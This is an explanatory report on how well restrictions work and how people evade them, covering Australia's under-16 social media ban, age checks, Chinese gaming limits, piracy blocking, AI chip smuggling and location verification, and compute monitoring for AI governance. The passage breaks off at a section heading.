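Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Each platform chooses its own age checks but can't rely only on the age users declare. Children and parents face no penalty.

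The law restricts only accounts, so a child who watches YouTube without logging in doesn't break it. Much of the remaining use is therefore legal avoidance.

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by early March 2026, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) from the regulator eSafety. The platforms reported these figures themselves. The figures count accounts, not children, and many children had several accounts, some of them unused. eSafety warned against judging a platform's compliance by the number of accounts it had removed.

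Surveys give a better idea of what changed. Before the ban, the regulator recruited 4,121 children, each with a parent, for a two-year study. eSafety's *Early days, early insights*, published in July 2026, compares answers from before the ban with answers three months after it began. The comparison covers only 803 of the children, aged 10 to 15.

| | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
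| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Used Pinterest, which the ban does not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used social media without their parent's knowledge (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

After the ban, the share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. About 13% of the children had an account before the ban but not after it. Most of them, 10% of the whole sample, still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and the other 3% had stopped using the platforms.

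The increase in messaging may be displacement, but the study had no comparison group, so it could also reflect the time of year or children getting older. Three months is also too early to judge a policy that aims to change how children grow up.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) estimated the ban's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16, to whom it applies, with those just over 16, who should be otherwise nearly identical. The estimate used data from 87 teenagers. The share who used social media every day differed by about 5 percentage points between the groups, but the margin of error ran from roughly −92 to +83 points, so the result is consistent with almost any effect.

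The simpler figures are slightly more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over. A partly effective ban would produce this pattern, but the older group had only about 100 people, and its rise amounts to six more daily users.

### Why most accounts survived

Children rarely needed clever tricks to keep their accounts. In its survey, the regulator asked the 357 children who still had an account why they did, and they could give more than one reason.

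| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get around the check | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
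| They used a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where a user is | 7.4% |

The use of tricks such as VPNs could grow if platforms began checking everyone. At present most children have no reason to bother.

In its March report, eSafety described several ways platforms had made the ban easy to get around. At least one invited children who had declared they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Face scans often misjudge people close to the cutoff, so many 14- and 15-year-olds were likely to pass. Most platforms did not check age when someone opened an account. Some turned away children who entered their real birth date but let them try again with a false one hours later.

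Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although the companies that supply the technology generally recommend no more than five. Suppose a face scan wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20% of the time. If each attempt were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%

after five attempts and 89% after ten. The real figures would be lower because the same face tends to get similar results, but a child can change the lighting or put on make-up between attempts.

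When parents tried to report their own children, some platforms demanded proof that they were the parents, such as a lawyer's letter, but did not ask for the same proof from people who vouched that a child was 16 or older. The platforms may have done this to keep users, but eSafety did not establish this motive.

Checking more children would probably help more than making each check more accurate. A commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile, reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (June 2026), found that 31% of children had ever had a face scan and that close to half of those passed as over 16. The scans therefore correctly identified only about 16% of all children as under 16. A perfect scan of the same children would raise this to 31%, while using the existing scan on every child would raise it to just over 50%.

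### Fines and the first year of enforcement

Fines are meant to give platforms a reason to check more users. The government has doubled the original maximum of A$49.5 million, and it now stands at A$109.2 million, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. The new figure is slightly more than double the old one, probably because the law sets fines in penalty units whose value changes over time. The regulator can now also demand documents from the companies and summon their current and former employees.

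To act against a platform, the regulator must prove that the platform failed to put reasonable systems in place, and showing that children still have accounts is not enough. In March it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it aimed to decide on enforcement in at least some of the cases by mid-year. In October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against all five. The investigations were still under way in early December, according to HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*.

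The threat may already have had some effect. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in December that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts since the ban began, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. Meta made about half of these removals after July and credited better AI detection. Wells replied that Meta should have used this technology a year earlier. But the total would also rise if children kept opening new accounts.

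Australia's High Court could still strike down the ban. It began hearing a challenge from Reddit and a digital rights group on November 3, according to Infobae's *Meta informa del cierre de otras 750.000 cuentas de menores* (2026).

### Age checks on pornography sites

In the United States, age checks on pornography sites have been stricter than most of Australia's, but many sites ignore the laws that require them. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 states had such laws in force by January 2026. The laws require sites to do more than ask visitors whether they are 18, for example by checking a government ID. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in June 2025.

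Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to measure how people responded to state age verification laws. They compared each state that had a law with a mix of states that had none, weighted to match the state's earlier searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPN services by 23.6%. The results held under many alternative choices of method.

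The fall and the rise are percentages of different totals, so they don't cancel out. If the complying site started with 100 searches and the other with 60, the total would drop 14%, from 160 to about 138. If both started with 100, the total would barely change. Lang and colleagues concluded that overall consumption probably fell.

Search data can't show how old the users are. Some of the 51% were presumably adults who were allowed to visit the site but didn't want to show ID. Teenagers, who couldn't pass the check, had more reason to look for a site without one. The laws may therefore have deterred many adults they weren't meant to restrict and affected minors less than the overall fall suggests.

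A state also has little power over a site based abroad, and a site cannot easily detect that a visitor using a VPN is really in Texas. Limits on which countries can use an AI service have the same VPN problem.

Barnes and colleagues cite work showing that in Britain, too, access to pornography sites fell by 30–50% after age checks began, while VPN subscriptions surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%. A British visitor using a VPN can appear to be in another country, so the measured fall probably overstates the real one.

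### Gaming limits and youth modes in China

China has the strictest limits on children's gaming. A 2019 rule allowed minors 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Game companies enforce the limits by making players register under their real names.

David Zendle and colleagues tested China's 2019 playtime rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), using data on more than 7 billion hours of play. After the rule took effect, an account was 14% more likely to be played heavily in a given week, which they considered too small a change to matter. An analysis of the 2021 rule gave similar results.

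The data did not include players' ages, so adults who played as much as before or more could hide a fall in play among children. It is also unclear how many children evaded the limits, because a child who plays on a grandparent's account looks like an adult to the game company.

Two Chinese short-video apps, Douyin and Kwai, show more directly how a strict control can fail when most children don't use it. Both have a "Youth Mode" that filters what children see. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) tested it and found no harmful videos among 5,863 collected on Douyin and 2,688 on Kwai. But only 41.5% of the 12- and 13-year-olds in the same study used Youth Mode, as did 30.6% of those aged 16 and 17.

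### Blocking one pirate site or many

Studies of online piracy provide the clearest comparison between blocking a few sites and blocking many, because British courts ordered internet providers to block different numbers of sites at different times. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Brett Danaher and colleagues tracked the browsing of a panel of internet users and compared those who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all.

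In 2012, internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the dominant piracy site. Its users moved to other pirate sites and VPN services, and did not use legal services more than before. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 did increase the use of legal services. In 2014, providers blocked 53 sites at once. People who had used those sites pirated less, and their use of legal subscription services rose by 7–12%.

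An earlier version of the research estimated that the 2014 blocks cut visits to the blocked sites by 90% and total piracy among their users by 22%. It found no increase in visits to pirate sites that remained open. These figures imply that the 53 blocked sites accounted for only about a quarter of their users' piracy. Plenty of alternatives remained, but some people evidently gave up rather than switch to them. One well-known site is easy to replace, but when many disappear together, a user may have to try several dead links before finding one that works, which makes a subscription more attractive.

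The film industry helped fund the research center behind these studies, so independent replication would be valuable. The three rounds of blocking also happened in different years, as legal streaming was becoming more popular. Comparing users of the blocked sites with people who did not use them should remove most of that trend, but it can't show whether the 2012 block would have worked better if legal services had been as good as they were in 2014.

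### Who bothers to get around a block

Anyone in these cases could have evaded the restriction with a little effort. Whether they did depended largely on how much they wanted the restricted content, and two studies of Chinese censorship show how much that can vary.

In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that the block led millions of people who had used Instagram every day to get VPNs, which also gave them access to every other blocked site. The new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook and began reading censored political pages on Wikipedia, though they had shown little interest in politics before.

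For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave about 1,800 university students in Beijing a free tool for getting past the censors. Nearly half never used it, and those who did use it spent almost no time on foreign news sites. The students had not lost anything, and many didn't think the blocked news was worth their time.

But weak demand can grow. For a few months, Chen and Yang also rewarded some students for reading a foreign newspaper, and those students kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended. This suggests that fear of the authorities was not the main reason the others had ignored foreign news. Censorship had worked partly by keeping people from learning what they were missing.

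The difference matters for Australia, where the ban took accounts away from teenagers who already used them every day, as the Instagram block did. Children who turn 12 or 13 under the ban will be more like the Beijing students, if their friends don't have accounts either. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier whose plan led to the national law, had this in mind when he spoke of "trying to get in early" in CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*.

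Children's expectations show early signs of changing. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds felt less pressure to allow what other parents allow. The regulator plans to survey the children in its study again in late 2027, when those who were 10 at the start will be about 12. Whether they have opened accounts by then will be a better test of the ban than how many 15-year-olds kept theirs.

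## How well has the tracking of AI chips worked?

US prosecutors have described a series of schemes in which restricted AI chips left the country with plausible paperwork and ended up in China. This happened even though chips should be much easier to track than social media accounts. A teenager who loses an account can open another for free, but a server full of AI chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and only a few companies make the chips.

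### Who checks where the chips go

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license from the US Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Until November 2026, they could send most of the same chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a license. The controls therefore depended on buyers in those countries telling the truth when they said they would keep the chips.

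Sellers ask buyers to sign a statement naming the end user, and some check further. The Taiwan subsidiary of Super Micro, a California server maker, sells servers with Nvidia's B300 chip only to buyers on an approved list. An order of eight or more servers triggers an inspection of the site where they will run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

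The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also visits some buyers after delivery, but it has few people for these visits. In 2025 it had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and its inspections had historically covered less than 1% of goods, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

Sellers' checks sometimes work. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* that in October 2023 a man from Atlanta ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, named a Thai company as the buyer, and certified that the servers were not destined for China. He later asked the seller to add two associates to an email thread. The seller noticed that one of them had a company based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai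 buyer and could not. The sale fell through, as did a later order for 500 servers. If the allegations are true, the certification was false, and only the two companies' checks stopped the sale.

### The prosecutions

The table lists the other main cases. An indictment is only an accusation, and a guilty plea settles the facts only for the person who makes it.

| Case | What prosecutors say happened | Stage reached |
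|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | A Southeast Asian company bought servers worth $2.5 billion, and at least $510 million worth went to China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Its owner sent servers worth over $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore | Charged, autumn 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | A businessman and his company exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million | Both pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
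| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Four people sent 400 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand | Charged, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Two people shipped chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China | Charged, 2025 |
| Flying Tiger Tech, Taiwan | Nine people bought 130 servers and sent 74 of them to China | Indicted, August 2026 |

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US cases. The court records include guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence.

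In the Super Micro case, the three defendants allegedly defeated two inspections. Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang worked for Super Micro, and Ting-Wei Sun was a broker. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that the accused deceived it. As the Southeast Asian company's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

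In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team was inspecting non-working dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection due in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved to the dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm to answer the inspector's questions.

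Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and Chang had not appeared in court.

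Counting boxes and reading stickers is a weak test because both are easy to copy. If half of the 2,107 servers were dummies, an auditor who opened and tested five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>). But a better test would not have helped if the auditor was on the smugglers' side, as in Gujarat.

In the $300 million case, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, in early October 2026. Prosecutors say he gave US manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies to send the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California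 man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*.

Other smugglers disguised the goods or the buyer. In Operation Gatekeeper, workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Alan Hsu, who pleaded guilty, had received more than $50 million from China to fund his scheme, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Tampa defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never taken part in a real estate deal. Law enforcement stopped two of their four shipments, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

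Taiwan has charged nine people over AI server exports to China, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese trading firm, got onto Super Micro's approved list and ordered 130 servers, supposedly for its own use. In September 2025, inspectors visited the data center it had named and found that the site could not run that many. According to Tom's Hardware, nobody objected, and a sales manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office told headquarters that the inspection was complete. One Super Micro manager who learned where the servers were going allegedly accepted a share of the commissions instead of reporting it.

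Sixteen of the servers went straight to China, 50 went through Indonesia and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The scheme collapsed over an export permit for the other 56. The inspectors had observed the problem, but the people who should have acted on it had a reason not to.

### Licenses for five more countries

The November 2026 rule targets the route that most of these schemes used. Lui allegedly took advantage of a gap in the rules, under which servers bound for Malaysia or Singapore needed no license. The new rule requires a license for servers bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The government named these five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. It also added a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates,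 except for preapproved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Officials will decide each application partly on how well the destination country enforces its own export controls. That gives governments a reason to police their resellers. Tax havens mostly lacked such a reason to catch other countries' tax evaders. Singapore had already charged three people with falsifying papers in 2025, and it is now investigating purchases of Super Micro's servers. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that the company had given only limited cooperation, which Super Micro disputes.

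Smugglers may respond by changing routes. The eight Taiwanese servers that went through Japan did not pass through any of the five countries. The exemption for buyers with US headquarters, whose purchases the exporter must report, spares American cloud companies a great deal of paperwork. But a front like Janford Realtor, which was a Florida company, might try to qualify.

### How many chips get through

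Estimates of how many restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2024 vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number at about 100,000, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). That figure came from a model whose results range from tens of thousands to one million, depending on the assumptions. The Atlantic Council gives 140,000.

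Ranges this wide are normal for such models. Suppose a model multiplies three uncertain numbers, such as the number of chips sold in a country, the share that resellers handle and the share of those that are diverted. If the true value of each could be anywhere from half to twice the best guess, the product could be eight times too high or too low. When the estimate is 100,000, the true number could be anywhere from 12,500 to 800,000.

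A *Financial Times* investigation found that chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months of 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI, but this is an expert's judgment rather than a count. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since 2022. But Nvidia had deliberately made these chips less powerful, so the number is not comparable with the others.

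Nvidia disputes that many chips have been diverted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026, the company was saying that the amount found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

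The prosecutions make the first of Nvidia's statements hard to defend but can't settle the second, though they suggest that the estimates are not absurdly high. Lui's 27 servers cost about $280,000 each, and servers of this type usually hold eight chips. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 would contain about 14,500 chips, and the full $2.5 billion worth would contain about 71,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because some of the servers held newer, more expensive chips and prosecutors have not said that every server went to China.

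The known cases don't add up to the total amount smuggled, because they leave out smuggling that nobody has detected. Cases also take years to appear. Lui's 2026 indictment concerns sales that began in 2023. Senator Cotton's office (2026) and Infobae report that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and is under criminal investigation in the United States. Megaspeed says that it obeys export laws. Depending on what investigators find, the company could add nothing to the total or more than all the cases above combined.

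A rise in prosecutions is as ambiguous as the count of vendors caught selling hake. It could mean that smuggling has grown or that the Justice Department has made prosecuting it a priority. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, has said he worries that the smuggling it catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". He is better informed than most people, but the claim also helps him argue for a larger budget.

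Checking a random sample of exported chips would give a much better estimate of how well tracking has worked, as re-checks do for pollution reports. Nobody can do this cheaply at present, because inspectors would have to go and find each chip in the sample.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification would instead use the chip itself to show where it is. GPS works poorly for this because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake. The leading proposal estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to reply to a message.

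A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a signature that only its own secret key can produce, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most

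2.5 × 300 = 750 kilometers

from the server. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometers away, so a chip there could not reply in less than about 13 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, though not Singapore.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, and a delay makes the chip look farther away than it is, which would raise suspicion. Signals travel through cables more slowly than light does in a vacuum, and rarely in a straight line, so a legitimate chip must be fairly close to a landmark to pass. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks.

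The remaining way to cheat is to take the secret key out of the chip and put it in a device in Malaysia. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says the key in Nvidia's chips is on the silicon itself and very difficult to remove. AI Frontiers notes that a smuggler who was motivated enough might buy the specialized tools to do it. Extracting keys from the chips in 2,107 servers would still take far more skill than moving stickers with a hair dryer.

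### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a similar bill followed in the House. The Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by December 4.

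Political support for the bill grew after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, following reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He returned 11 days later. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the scandal had won over more of his colleagues.

The case for the Act is that it would check far more chips than inspectors can visit. Officers could start with chips that had stopped replying or replied too slowly, instead of choosing warehouses with little evidence. Better information may also help honest buyers, since a Malaysian data center that can prove where its chips are should find it easier to get one of the new licenses.

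How well tracking works depends largely on which methods the rules accept. Besides signals from the chip, the bill allows inspections of premises and sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae. Prosecutors say smugglers have already evaded both inspections and sworn statements. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that they were also the cheapest.

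### Objections to tracking, and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, when he asked, that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Transformer notes that researchers have demonstrated the reply-time method on H100 chips.

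Nvidia's own products also weaken the objection. In December 2025, it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software so that the US government can audit where the chips are. The requirement would not cover everyone, and some of the alleged smugglers were trading firms and brokers, which might never count as neoclouds.

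CSIS, which collects the most detailed objections, warns that users could fool the system with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays, especially in a country that controls its own networks. This is a serious problem for methods that look up a chip's internet address, but much less so for methods that time the chip's reply, because a proxy near the landmark can't sign the reply without the chip's key, and passing the message on to China takes time.

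Chips that don't reply are harder to deal with, because they may simply be disconnected or switched off. Some data centers stay off the internet for security, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. If the system ignored silent chips, it would repeat the mistake of US air pollution rules, which ignore missing readings, and smugglers would keep their chips offline. Treating every silent chip as stolen would produce many false alarms. The regulator could instead give owners a few months to reconnect a chip or show it to an inspector, though that would still require more staff than the bureau has.

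Critics also worry about security, because a chip that reports to an outside server gives hackers another way in. They compare the plan with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US proposal to build government access into encrypted phones. Supporters reply that timing reveals only roughly where a chip is, not what it is computing. As introduced, the bill banned features that would weaken security and did not require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would make each advanced chip verify a license before it could connect.

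The cost looks modest. Estimates put the software update at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is less than the price of 50 of the servers Lui allegedly ordered. CSIS says companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and staff. It calls the bill's original six-month deadline unrealistic, since major changes to a chip take two to three years. Supporters say no new chip is needed, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the update could be ready in six months.

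The objection that tracking would lose customers' trust is the hardest to test. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could track users or be shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Buyers elsewhere might choose Chinese chips to avoid American tracking. So far those chips have been much less powerful, and China can't make enough for itself, so few large buyers had a good alternative in 2025. That could change as Chinese production grows.

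### How chips compare with other smuggled goods

Cold medicine is perhaps the closest parallel among the earlier cases. A few large plants make pseudoephedrine, just as a few companies design AI chips and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In both cases, monitoring becomes difficult after the first sale, when the goods pass to many sellers who earn money from each customer. But a chip, unlike a box of tablets, can transmit its location. It is also harder to hide, because it needs electricity and usually a data center to be useful.

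But the profits are much larger than in most of those cases. A smuggler who drove 1,000 cartons of cigarettes from Virginia to New York avoided $55,500 in tax. The Taiwanese defendants allegedly made $21.2 million, or nearly $290,000 for each of the 74 servers. People who don't expect to be caught won't see smuggling as "a losing proposition", which is what Nvidia called it after Lui's arrest, according to NDTV Profit.

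Suppose the nine defendants had split the money evenly, at about $2.4 million each, and had faced a 5% chance of punishment. By Becker's formula, deterring them would have taken a penalty as bad for each of them as losing more than $47 million. Fines are rarely that large. The US maximum of 20 years in prison for an export violation might be that bad for some people, so the problem is more likely to be a low chance of detection than the size of the sentence.

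Rewarding informants may help detect these schemes, since several depended on insiders who kept quiet. The Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Under such a law, a Super Micro manager who discovered a scheme could have weighed a reward for reporting it against a share of the commissions.

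US policy on chip exports has been less consistent than the prosecution of smugglers. In late 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Buyers who can get H200s legally have less reason to pay smugglers, but an H200 in China is no longer proof of a crime, so breaches are harder to recognize. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2025 that tracking makes sense only if the government still cares about limiting China's access.

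Support in Congress for restrictions has since grown. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and another measure attached to the defense bill would ban sales of its more advanced Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months. Together with the November rule against renting compute to Chinese companies, this removes the main legal substitutes for smuggled chips. If demand in China stays this strong, smuggling will probably become more profitable just as the authorities get better tools to detect it.

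## Could monitoring detect forbidden uses of computing power?

To enforce limits on the use of computing power, a regulator or treaty body would need to know where large amounts of it are, who is using them and what for. Location alone is not enough, because a server in a licensed Malaysian data center can train a model for a company in China, and a developer in Texas can exceed a limit on training without moving any chips.

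*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between uses of computing power that the operator has declared and those it has not. For declared uses, inspectors must check that the developer produced a model as it claims and that the model has the properties the rules require. They must also rule out undeclared uses, both in data centers they know about and in hidden ones. Hidden data centers will probably be the harder problem, as hidden sites have been for nuclear inspectors.

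Existing rules mostly rely on what developers declare. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, Britain and the United States have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

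The table shows which of the three questions each proposed tool can answer.

| Tool | Where is the compute? | Who is using it? | What for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and usage records | Only at that provider | Yes, unless the customer is a front | Shows the amount, not the purpose |
| Workload classification | No | No | Type of work, if nobody disguises it |
| Power monitoring | Large sites only | No | No |
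| On-site inspection | Known sites | Partly | Only with access to records or code |
| Chip registry | Registered chips | Shows the owner, not the renter | No |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Customer checks and usage records

Know-your-customer checks for compute are modeled on those in banking. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, and report high-risk ones to the government. They argued that renting is easier to control than selling, because a government can't recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) added that providers could also verify what their customers were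 doing.

Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information, since they bill by the chip-hour. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, which comes to 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the work uses 40% of that capacity, the total is about

10,000 × 2.6 million seconds × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

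which is the EU's threshold. The provider can tell from the bill alone that this customer may have trained a model that the law covers.

A cloud provider can't tell from a customer's bill whether the customer trained a new model. A company that spent the month using a finished model to answer questions from millions of users would run up the same charges. Each provider's records also cover only the computing power it supplies, and they are least useful for the largest developers, because some of them own their data centers and so report their own usage.

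A front company with genuine papers passes identity checks, so the provider has to find out who owns and controls the customer. Banks have struggled with this for decades.

### Classifying workloads from coarse signals

A provider could go further and infer the type of work from signals that don't expose the customer's code or data, such as power draw, network traffic, and chip and memory use. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy and synchronized for weeks, a pattern unlike that of most other computing. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

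Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs that customers should have reported, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It would flag 95 of the 100 training runs, but also 495 of the other 9,900 jobs. Somebody would have to look more closely at all 590 flagged jobs, about five in six of which would be false alarms.

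The bigger problem is that the 95% figure comes from users with nothing to hide. Ansari says nobody has systematically tested how accurate these classifiers are when a customer deliberately disguises training as something else, and considers the method ready for cooperative customers but not for hostile ones. Chilean fish vendors learned to hide hake within a month of the first inspections, and a company training a forbidden model would have far more money and skill to hide it.

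Power use alone can reveal that a large data center exists, and infrared images can pick up the heat from an undeclared site. By 2025, the largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 American households. But training a model called BLOOM drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts, as much as about 120 households, which would not stand out on a power grid.

A power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm, and a regulator would need one before acting on a reading.

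### Splitting work to stay under a threshold

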